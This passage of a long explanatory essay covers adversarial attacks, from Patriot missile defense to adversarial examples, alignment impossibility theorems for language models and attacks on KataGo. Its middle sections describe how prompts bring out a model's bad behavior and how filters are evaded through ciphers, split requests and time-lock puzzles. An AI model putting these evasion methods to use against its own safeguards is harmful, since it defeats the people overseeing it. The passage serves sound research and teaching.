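We still don't know whether a cheap countermeasure would have worked, because the Soviet Union never carried out any of the Protivodeystviye measures. The Soviets had prepared them in case arms negotiations failed or the United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. The favorable estimates also came from a defense industry with an interest in building the weapons. Three of the anti-SDI projects did reach flight tests by 1990, including a gliding warhead carrier that flew twice that year. Russia tested the glider again in 2004 and presented it as part of its response to a newer American defense.

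### Patriot in the Gulf War

Sullivan and colleagues note that ballistic missile defense was first used in combat in the 1991 Gulf War. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* counts 86 Iraqi Scud strikes on Saudi Arabia and Israel. Iraq had extended the missiles' range by lengthening the fuel section and lightening the warhead. One version, the Al Hussein, had a range of 400 miles and carried a 550-pound explosive warhead, compared with 1,000 pounds on the original.

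The modified Scuds tended to break apart as they re-entered the atmosphere. The pieces fell alongside the warhead and in effect acted as unintended decoys, so Patriot had trouble picking the warhead out.

Iraq wanted range and the breakup was a side effect, so these missiles were not adversary-chosen inputs. The war therefore supports Parnas's point that programmers would not know the characteristics of their targets beforehand, but it offers little evidence of how well an opponent can search for weaknesses. In a longer war, Iraqi engineers could have tried to make later missiles break up in more confusing ways, but only if they understood how the breakup was affecting the defense.

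Near the end of the Gulf War, a Scud got past a Patriot battery and hit an American barracks near Dhahran, killing 28 people. The Army blamed "an inexact computer software calculation". The error was an ordinary fault that came to light in combat, and Iraq had done nothing to cause it.

Nobody knows how many Scuds Patriot stopped. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, claimed 33 out of 33 early in the war, and President George H. W. Bush later claimed 41 out of 42. According to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*, the Army eventually lowered its figures from more than 80 percent to 70 percent in Saudi Arabia and from 50 percent to 40 percent in Israel. Steven Hildreth, a defense specialist at the Congressional Research Service, told a House committee that the Army's 1991 data would support a claim of only one destroyed warhead.

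*Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, found strong evidence of a kill, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in about 9 percent of Patriot engagements. Another 16 percent had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that an interceptor had come close. The GAO could not calculate a true kill rate because the Army had not collected performance data during the war. The 9 percent includes only well-documented kills, so Patriot may have destroyed more Scuds.

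Lewis and Postol (1993), who thought the rate was very low, studied press videos of the engagements. They acknowledged that American television shows only 30 frames a second. A warhead falling at 1,500 meters a second moves 50 meters between frames, which makes it hard to tell whether an explosion hit it. Most of the information on where warheads had landed was still secret. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman replied that the critics had defined failure so broadly that Patriot could hardly have succeeded. Two of the three worked for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, though that doesn't make them wrong. Outsiders could not settle the argument because the best evidence was either secret or had never existed.

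The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the early claims had helped prompt Congress to approve a large increase in spending on a missile defense for American territory.

### Russian missiles over Ukraine

In Ukraine the attacks recur, and both sides can study the results and try again.

The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve's *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2025) reports that by the middle of 2025 Ukraine had struggled to use Patriot consistently because Russia's ballistic missiles could now change course and maneuver instead of following a traditional ballistic path. In an attack on June 28, Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles. The finding about the flight paths came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, as TWZ's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles*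 points out, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

The Financial Times then analyzed Ukrainian air force figures collected by the Centre for Information Resilience, a London organization. Ukraine had stopped 37 percent of ballistic missiles in August 2025 and 6 percent in September, according to the account in Banker's *Русия модернизира ракетите си, за да преодолее въздушната отбрана на Украйна* (2025). The fall came even though Russia had launched fewer missiles in September. (UNN's *Russian missile modernization outpaces Ukrainian Patriot defense system* dates the higher figure to July.)

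An interceptor has to fly to where the incoming missile will be. The battery's software predicts this point from the missile's path so far, so a late turn makes the prediction wrong. The interceptor then loses speed correcting its course, with only seconds left. A Ukrainian air force spokesman gave much the same explanation in Euromaidan Press' *Russia made its missiles smarter*, and added that the modified missiles carry radar decoys. He did not think the changes made interception impossible.

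In *Що сталося з українською протиракетною обороною?*, Fabian Hoffmann doubts that the maneuvers were new. Russia's ground-launched missile entered service in 2006 and could always maneuver near its target, and Western engineers designed their interceptors with such missiles in mind. He thinks a steeper final dive is a more plausible change, because it gives an interceptor less time. Russia could make that change in software alone. Its engineers may have noticed that missiles on steep paths got through more often and then programmed more of them to fly that way.

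If Hoffmann is right, Russia searched much as the searcher in the 30-bit example did, keeping whatever improved the score. The engineers would have needed only to compare flight paths with results, without knowing why a steep dive worked. Soviet planners couldn't make that comparison against SDI. Russia also gets information from its drones, which it sends partly to test the air defenses before it launches missiles, according to Portfolio's *Árulkodó számok* (2024).

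The defenders learn from the same attacks. A Western official told the Financial Times that the first sign of the Russian improvements was a marked drop in the interception rate. Ukraine shares its data with the Pentagon and with Patriot's manufacturers, who use it to update the system, though the updates often lag behind the Russian changes. Parnas had said that software becomes reliable through repairs in use. Patriot's engineers can make those repairs, but only after some missiles have got through.

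Not every Russian adaptation worked. In July 2025 Russia began sending missiles and drones at different altitudes and having them circle Kyiv before approaching from all sides. The inspectors general cited press reports that these tactics did not get significantly more missiles and drones to their targets.

### What else lowers an interception rate

The record before 2025 makes it harder to blame the new flight paths for September's 6 percent. Portfolio reported in May 2024 that Ukraine had stopped only 10 percent of ballistic missiles over the previous six months, at a time when it had few Patriot systems. American deliveries of interceptors were slow again in 2025. An interception rate combines two things:

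share stopped = share of missiles fired at × share of those that the interceptors hit

A steeper dive mainly lowers the second factor, while an empty launcher lowers the first. The public figures give only the product.

In 2026 the first factor probably mattered more. On the night of July 5, Russia launched 23 Iskander-M ballistic missiles and six other high-speed missiles, and Ukraine stopped none of them. It had previously intercepted about a third of the ballistic missiles in large attacks. That rate tended to improve around the times President Volodymyr Zelensky announced new Patriot deliveries, according to a Bloomberg analysis of air force data published in The Straits Times as *Ukraine now struggles to intercept ballistic missiles, data show*. Russia had also been firing more Iskander-Ms in each attack, so a fixed supply of interceptors covered a smaller share of them.

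The shortage became worse that autumn. UNIAN's *Українська ППО збила лише 8% російських балістичних ракет за три місяці* reports 26 interceptions from September to November against an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, or about 8 percent. Independent researchers estimated the number launched because the air force does not publish it. Fakti's *Ukraine is running low on missiles for Patriot systems* (2026) cites average American deliveries of 12 interceptors a month that year, compared with the 150 or so that Zelensky said Ukraine needed. At that pace, Ukraine would receive 36 interceptors in three months, enough to stop about 11 percent of the 331 missiles if every one hit, plus whatever it could stop with existing stocks. With so few interceptors, the 8 percent rate is almost no evidence about Patriot's software.

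The figures for Ukraine's air defense as a whole look much better. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026), in a later report of the same title, states that Ukraine stopped 88.1 percent of drones and missiles from January to March 2026, up from 81.2 percent in the previous quarter. That average mostly reflects drones. The report also includes a running count of the ten weapons Russia has launched most often, in which the Iskander-M and a similar North Korean missile account for about 840 of 94,000 launches. With that mix, if the interception rate for those missiles fell from a third to zero, the overall rate would drop by only 0.3 percentage points. The overall rate can therefore improve while the defense is failing against the most dangerous weapons.

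Russia has attacked much more than Patriot's calculations. It uses drones and cruise missiles to saturate the defense and distract its radar operators, and it aims smaller groups of ballistic missiles at places without advanced air defense. These methods would work even against a battery with perfect software. They support the general warning about opponents who adapt, but they aren't evidence of how often a chosen input makes a program fail.

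### The new plan for a national defense

The United States is again planning a national missile defense, Golden Dome, which like SDI is supposed to include interceptors in orbit. Patriot's record is a poor guide to how often those interceptors would hit, because Patriot works close to the ground against missiles that fly a few hundred kilometers.

The war in Ukraine is more useful as evidence about how defenders learn. Patriot's engineers can respond to a drop in the interception rate with an update, then see in later attacks whether it helped. Golden Dome's engineers, like SDI's, might get no such feedback before a real nuclear attack.

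The attacker would also have no earlier attacks to learn from. Russia has fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Ukraine and could observe which ones got through, but it cannot rehearse a nuclear attack on the United States. Golden Dome is therefore less likely to face a steeper dive that engineers discover by trial and error than a countermeasure they can develop without testing it against the real system. Russia has some countermeasures of this kind left over from the 1980s. Podvig thinks it could probably revive Naryad-V, an interceptor designed to destroy satellites, which the Soviet Union tested once in November 1990.

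## What mathematics shows about chosen inputs and possible defenses

After a battle, it is often unclear why an interceptor missed. Mathematics gives more definite answers, though usually about simplified systems. Some theorems about machine learning prove that inputs that make a system fail must exist, while others prove that a particular set of inputs contains none.

### Why a chosen change does more than a random one

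An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a trained model gives a wrong output. This is odd because camera noise also changes every pixel slightly, and classifiers usually still label the image correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained the difference in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) using a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a label based on whether the total is above or below a threshold.

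Suppose the model has 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a small gray image with brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is 1. An attacker who raises each pixel by 0.01 shifts the total by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.01, most of the changes cancel and the total typically shifts by √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. The chosen change shifts the total 100 times as far as the random one. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so with a million inputs it would be 1,000. The eye would hardly notice either change, since 0.01 is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

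A shift of 100 can change the classification only if the total was within 100 of the threshold. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives the general rule that the shortest change that flips a linear classifier's output is the gap between the total and the threshold, divided by the length of the weight vector. Here that length is √10,000, or 100. An image whose total is 50 above the threshold is therefore 0.5 from the boundary, and lowering every pixel by 0.005 moves it to the boundary.

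Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent after they changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range in the worst direction for the model, although people could still read the digits.

They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because designers make them behave almost linearly so they are easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that network outputs were less linear along the directions an attack chooses than along random ones. The arithmetic for linear models is still correct, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail.

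### Rare errors in many dimensions

Another explanation starts from the ordinary error rate. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduces a task simple enough to analyze completely. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space, on one of two spheres with the same center and radii of 1 and 1.3. The model has to tell which sphere the point is on.

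"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network trained on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The network made no errors on 20 million new points. The researchers then searched for errors by moving points along the surface of a sphere, so that the correct answer never changed. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

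This happens because nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is close to its equator, whichever point one calls the pole. The best arrangement for a defender is to gather all the errors into one cap around a pole. But a cap that covers even 1 percent of the surface has to reach almost to the equator, so it is close to nearly every point. Gilmer and colleagues proved that no model can beat this arrangement, which gives approximately

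average distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where μ is the error rate and n is the number of dimensions. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 percent puts the nearest error at most about 0.10 away. At one error in ten million the limit is about 0.23. The defender has made errors 100,000 times rarer and little more than doubled the distance an attacker must travel.

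A network is completely safe from adversarial inputs only if it makes no errors at all, which is possible on this task. A simpler network, whose structure suited spheres, learned a perfect solution when it had unlimited training data. When trained on a million points, it made no errors in 20 million tests, but more than 300 of its 500 coefficients were outside the range required for a perfect solution, so it would still misclassify some inputs.

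Real images aren't spread evenly over spheres, so Gilmer and colleagues doubted that their limit applied to them unchanged. For handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 percent of images and whose average distance from an image was 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 percent had errors only 1.3 away. Better training could therefore improve robustness considerably before geometry limited it. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the limit to other distributions, but applying it requires knowing the distribution.

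Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, got closer to real images by measuring how often classifiers fail when random noise covers the picture. If the boundary of the error region is flat, as in a linear model, then

distance to the nearest error = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the strength of the noise on each pixel value and μ is the error rate in that noise. Noise of 0.1 and an error rate of 1 percent give a distance of 0.23. A small color photograph contains 3,072 pixel values, so the typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far. Ford and colleagues found that several real classifiers came close to this formula. The adversarial examples were about as near as the errors in noise would lead one to expect.

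Random testing is more useful for image classifiers than it was for the 30-bit system, which had one isolated failing input, because a classifier's errors form large connected regions. If heavy random noise sometimes pushes an image into one of these regions, a much smaller change in the right direction will probably do the same.

### Whether adversarial examples are unavoidable

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved limits that apply to any classifier, however its designers build or train it. Consider all possible images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a label that the classifier gives to no more than half of them. Draw a random image that belongs to that class. The probability that the classifier either mislabels it or gives a different label to some image within distance ε is at least

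1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U measures how concentrated the class is. It is the highest density of the class's images, relative to an even spread over all possible images. If U and ε are both 1, the probability is at least 99.97 percent. A distance of 1 is small, equivalent to changing each of 100 pixel values by a tenth of its range.

But a class with U equal to 1 would look like television static. Real photographs and digits occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, so their U can be enormous. The standard set of handwritten digits uses images with 784 pixels. If a class of such images is spread evenly over those in which each pixel stays within one half of its range, U is 2⁷⁸⁴, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 9.3. That is no longer a small change, since any two images are at most 28 apart.

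Experiments by Shafahi and colleagues are consistent with this. They compared enlarged handwritten digits with small color photographs. Both kinds of image had about 3,000 pixel values, but the photographs, which vary much more, were far easier to attack. The number of pixel values therefore can't fully explain how easy an image is to attack.

The theorem also requires the classifier to label every image. A classifier that may answer "don't know" can escape the limit, though an attacker can then alter good images so that it gives that answer. The theorem's definition of an adversarial example also includes any nearby image that gets a different label, even if the new label is correct. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an ill-posed question, because the limit depends on the data, the kind of change and the attacker's strength. Nobody knows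 the exact distribution of real images.

### Prompts that bring out rare behavior

There is no obvious way to measure a small change to a sentence, so theorists needed a different approach for language models. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

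P is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the two components, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Safety training may make α tiny, but a prompt changes the weights because a language model continues a text in keeping with what came before. Each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies that component's odds by roughly e^β, where β measures how much the two components differ per sentence.

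Suppose that α is one in a billion and β is 5. Each such sentence multiplies the odds by about 148, and after five sentences the bad component is ahead by about 72 to 1. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's expected behavior score within ε of the worst-case level that defines the bad component. On their scale from −1 to +1, an ε of 0.1 again gives about five sentences. If training made the behavior a thousand times rarer still, the attacker would need only one or two more.

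The theorem assumes that the model's weights stay fixed, that nothing else controls its behavior while it runs, and that it accepts a prompt of the required length. It also assumes that the bad component stays bad after every prompt and that the two components remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. The bad sentences must belong to a component that a prompt can strengthen. It isn't enough for them to have some tiny probability, since language models generally give that to every sentence.

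Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, an openly available model from Meta. They couldn't extract its bad component, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used that copy's sentences as the prompt. They estimated from their measurements that the original model would start behaving badly after about three sentences, which was close to what happened. The result supports the mechanism, but the main trait they tested was agreeableness, so it doesn't show that three sentences would extract instructions for a weapon.

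A developer can force the attack to be longer by placing well-behaved text before the user's prompt. The required length grows roughly in proportion to the length of that text. The effect of safety training is less certain. It reduces α, but in these experiments β was about five times higher in the trained model than in the untrained one, and a higher β shortens the attack. The researchers conjectured that training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to reach.

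### What a filter cannot guarantee

The theorem assumes a model with no outside controls, so a developer might add a filter that inspects prompts or replies. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why no filter can judge meaning perfectly.

The first uses Rice's theorem. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, such as being malware. The same limit applies to a filter that judges programs. But the theorem assumes unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers. A filter could also block every program it can't analyze, though this would make the model less useful to programmers.

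The second argument applies to texts of limited length. A user can ask the model to write its answer in a code, such as one that shifts every letter three places. The user can decode the reply, so it is as harmful as the plain version. Suppose a filter permits some texts and forbids others. For any permitted text, some reversible code turns a forbidden text into it. If the user might know that code, the filter must forbid the permitted text too, so it has to permit everything or nothing.

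This proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes, that the filter doesn't have the user's code, and that the filter must treat a text as forbidden if it might be a forbidden text in disguise. The last assumption is very strong. A simple cipher turns English into gibberish, which a filter can block, though this also affects people with an honest use for it. A code that turns a dangerous recipe into a convincing letter about gardening may exist, but the attacker has to find it and explain it to the model.

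Splitting up the request is easier. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment. The attacker can ask for each harmless function in a separate conversation and assemble the parts, so no single reply needs to break a rule. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary security measures, including access controls and user monitoring, instead of relying on a better classifier.

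In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to reach a related result. A time-lock puzzle lets a sender seal a message quickly, but nobody can open it without a set amount of computation. Using a time-lock puzzle, an attacker can seal a harmful request inside a prompt that looks innocent. The model does enough computation to open it, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot detect that the prompt contains a hidden request.

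Their main theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, that there is a large variety of innocent prompts, and that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings while in use. They defend the speed assumption by noting that if a filter were as powerful as the model, a developer could use it in place of the model, but would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

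Their result for output filters holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model does. They show that for every model, another model exists whose harmful replies no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's replies. This theorem also uses a specially constructed definition of harm, and it doesn't apply if harm is easy to recognize in a reply.

Both theorems establish that some model defeats the filters. Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct for prompts may behave in a contrived way, but they reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million by exploiting a seemingly theoretical flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a good reason to take the construction seriously, but it isn't evidence that any deployed model solves time-lock puzzles in its prompts. Their broader conclusion, that external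 filters cannot make AI safe, goes beyond the theorems if "safe" means an acceptable level of risk, because a filter that fails against the best possible attack can still stop most attackers.

### Guarantees within a stated set

Defenders can prove things too. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe a way to turn any image classifier into one with a guarantee. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. No change to the image shorter than

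R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter this answer. The strength of the noise is σ, p_A is the probability that the original classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up.

If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, then R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16. An attacker who moves the image by 0.5 can reduce the winning answer's share of the vote from 99 percent to about 91 percent at worst. At a distance of 1.16, its share could fall to half, so the guarantee ends there. In the earlier linear example, changing 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each moved the image a distance of 1. A smoothed classifier with these probabilities would give the same answer after that attack or any other change of that length.

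The formula resembles the one from Ford and colleagues, and for two classes it gives the same distance. Ford and colleagues used theirs to estimate how near a classifier's errors are, while this one gives a radius within which the result of the vote cannot change. The original classifier may still make mistakes well inside that radius, but they don't change the result as long as they are rare among the noisy inputs.

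Adding more noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture, which makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers within a distance of 0.5 for 49 percent of test images, using a classifier that was right on 67 percent of unaltered ones. At a distance of 3, they could guarantee correct answers for 12 percent, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44 percent. They had to estimate the probabilities from samples, so each guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which more sampling can reduce.

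The guarantee covers only a ball of images, those within a straight-line distance R of the input image. Cohen and colleagues proved that the two probabilities cannot guarantee anything larger, because for any change longer than R, some original classifier has the same probabilities but produces a different vote. If the attacker changes each of the 10,000 pixels by 0.02 instead of 0.01, the distance is 2 and the guarantee no longer applies, though a person might still see no difference. Shifting a detailed picture sideways by one pixel can produce a much larger distance. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions that protect sets of other shapes, but someone still has to choose the shape in advance.

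Parnas had the same objection to proofs about missile defense software, because nobody could trust the specification. For images, "every change shorter than 1.16" is at least a precise specification. It is much harder to write one for "every way of asking for a dangerous recipe". A limit on the size of changes also wouldn't cover decoy balloons, since a balloon is not a slightly altered warhead.

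### Existence and the cost of finding

Most of the negative theorems prove that a breaking input exists. The 30-bit system had one too, but the effort needed to find it depended on the feedback. Shafahi and colleagues point out that adversarial examples might exist but be too hard to compute in practice.

Cryptography already depends on this distinction. A 128-bit key is an input that breaks the system, and everybody knows it exists. But if guessing is the only method, an attacker testing a billion keys a second would need more than 10²¹ years on average to find it. Cryptographers usually cannot prove that no shortcut exists, so confidence in the system rests partly on the assumption that there is none.

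Theoretical results are mixed on how hard it is to find adversarial inputs to machine learning models. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. But an attacker only needs an error that is near enough, and a standard search found many. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites an earlier proof that, in certain networks with random weights, a single step of such a search finds an adversarial example. Wolf and colleagues' proof also shows how to construct the prompt, but the attacker needs a good imitation of the model's bad component to do so.

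A proof that attacks require a lot of effort would be more useful to a defender than a proof that none exist, because it could hold even if an occasional input caused a failure. Widely used machine learning methods lack such proofs, so researchers have to find out by experiment how much effort an attack requires. Every successful attack sets only an upper limit on that effort, because someone may later find an easier one.

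## Laboratory attacks on image classifiers and game-playing systems

Spammers try to fool trained filters by disguising the words that the filters look for and adding words that are common in legitimate email. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that nearly every data mining method was built on the assumption that the source of its data would not adapt to the method, which isn't true of spam. A filter's accuracy can drop quickly once spammers learn to defeat it, and the only remedy at the time was to keep rebuilding the filter by hand.

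Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter. They calculated the spammer's best way to disguise messages from a filter, then built a new filter that accounted for those disguises. The new filter did much better than an ordinary one in their experiments, although the calculation assumed that the spammer knew the filter perfectly.

### Following the gradient

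*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) described a more general attack. The target was a program that gives each PDF file a score and flags the file as malware if the score is zero or higher. The attacker starts with a malicious file and computes the gradient of the score, which lists how fast the score changes as each feature changes. The attacker then shifts the features slightly in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and repeats this until the score stops falling. If a shift takes the file beyond a set distance from the original, the attacker moves it back to that distance.

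The range of permitted changes depends on the task. Removing content from a malicious PDF wasn't feasible, so the attacker could only add content. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of these attacks, reports that adding fewer than ten keywords could get a file past a linear detector. An attacker who can't see inside the detector can collect similar files, train a substitute detector on them and attack the substitute instead.

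The same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that barely visible changes to an image could make classifiers mislabel it. A change computed for one network could also fool another trained on different images, which helps explain why an attack developed on a substitute model can work against the intended target.

Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the attack on images to a single step:

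x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the image and L is the loss, which is high when the model is wrong. The gradient ∇L has one entry for each pixel value, positive if brightening that pixel would raise the loss and negative if darkening it would. The attacker ignores the size of each entry and changes every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. The searcher in the 30-bit example needed one try for each bit, but an attacker who has the network's weights can compute the directions for thousands of pixel values at once.

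A gradient is exact only at the image where the attacker computed it. Networks aren't perfectly linear, so a direction that is harmful at the start of a long step may be harmless by the end. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many short steps and computing a new gradient after each one:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L at x(t)) )

Each step has length α, and if a step takes a pixel past the limit, Π moves it back to the limit. Suppose a pixel starts at brightness 100 out of 255, the limit is a change of 8 levels, and each step is 2 levels. Four upward steps take the pixel to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so Π returns it to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the pixel moves back down.

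To examine how close this search comes to the worst possible image, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that a few isolated images might have much higher losses and that their search would probably miss them.

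### Training on the attacks

The obvious defense is to train the model on altered images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues explained that this was impractical with Szegedy's original attack because each altered image took too much computing. Faster attacks made it possible. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of this adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

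The weights of the network are θ, the correct label is y and δ is any permitted change to the image x. The computer first searches for the maximum by running projected gradient descent on a batch of training images. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and repeats both steps with the updated network and the next batch. In effect, this minimizes the local version of worst-case risk instead of average-case risk.

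The attack may miss the true maximum loss, so a low loss under attack does not guarantee robustness in the way that Cohen and colleagues' proof does for smoothed classifiers.

Mądry and colleagues' best networks still classified more than 89 percent of handwritten digits correctly under the strongest attacks the researchers tried. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs of ten kinds of object, they classified 46 percent correctly. The researchers thought secure neural networks were "within reach" and published their models, inviting others to break them.

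### Defenses that passed their authors' tests

Many researchers tried defenses that needed less computation than adversarial training, such as detecting altered images and rejecting them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten such detectors from seven papers and got past all of them.

One of these defenses adds an "adversarial" category to a classifier and trains it to put altered images there. It flagged 98.5 percent of altered handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about the extra category. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack directly on the modified classifier. It succeeded every time, and the average alteration was only about 10 percent larger than against the unprotected classifier. Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness against an attacker who knew the defense, three added a little, and two helped only on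 simple data such as digits.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defenses from a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker, whether or not their designers had intended this. A defense might, for example, first clean up each picture with a step that has no usable gradient. The researchers ran that step normally but computed the gradient as if it had left the picture unchanged. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. When a defense altered pictures at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

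These methods defeated six of the seven defenses completely, reducing their accuracy to 9 percent or less. The seventh's accuracy fell to 55 percent. All seven defenses had cut off the attacker's feedback without removing the errors.

The other two defenses used adversarial training. The one from Mądry and colleagues kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost exactly what they had claimed.

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of a useless gradient. For example, if random guessing finds failing images that a gradient attack misses, the gradient attack isn't working properly. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that other researchers turned five of these signs into a checklist and treated defenses that showed none of them as sound. But some defenses with useless gradients pass the checklist.

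Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, reported that the share of new defenses tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked 13 recent defenses and substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 using existing techniques. The defenders had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defense without working out how to change it for their own.

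Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defenses to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, though they chose them before knowing the results. The pattern also has a plausible cause, since someone who has built a defense has little reason to keep attacking it once the first few attacks fail. No single attack would have beaten all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate this kind of testing.

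Adversarial training has improved considerably since then. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a best result on CIFAR-10 of 75.28 percent accuracy under attack, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 8 levels. Another paper from the same summer, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), ranks a different model first. Bunzel's top result is not new, since all 98 models in the comparison for this test are from 2024 or earlier.

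An attacker can still defeat this classifier on about a quarter of the pictures. Making a classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. The top model gets 6.4 percent of them wrong, compared with 0.5 percent for the best undefended classifier. Some of that gap comes from differences in design. On average, the 98 models are 12 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended classifier, but 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

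A patient human attacker might also push the 75 percent lower, because AutoAttack uses the same method on every model.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the program explores possible continuations before choosing a move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Every opponent in Go tries to win, so KataGo had in a sense always trained against an adversary.

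The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't use its weights or gradients. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it wouldn't imitate its opponent. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An adversary that loses every game gets little useful feedback, so the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

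Their first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while a few scattered stones still kept KataGo from getting credit for most of its territory. This worked in 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, and training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. But the trick was close to a technicality, and once the researchers added a rule about when KataGo could pass, the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

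They repeated the training against this patched version, and the new adversary found a much deeper weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary won 97 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough search to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour even on a high-end home computer.

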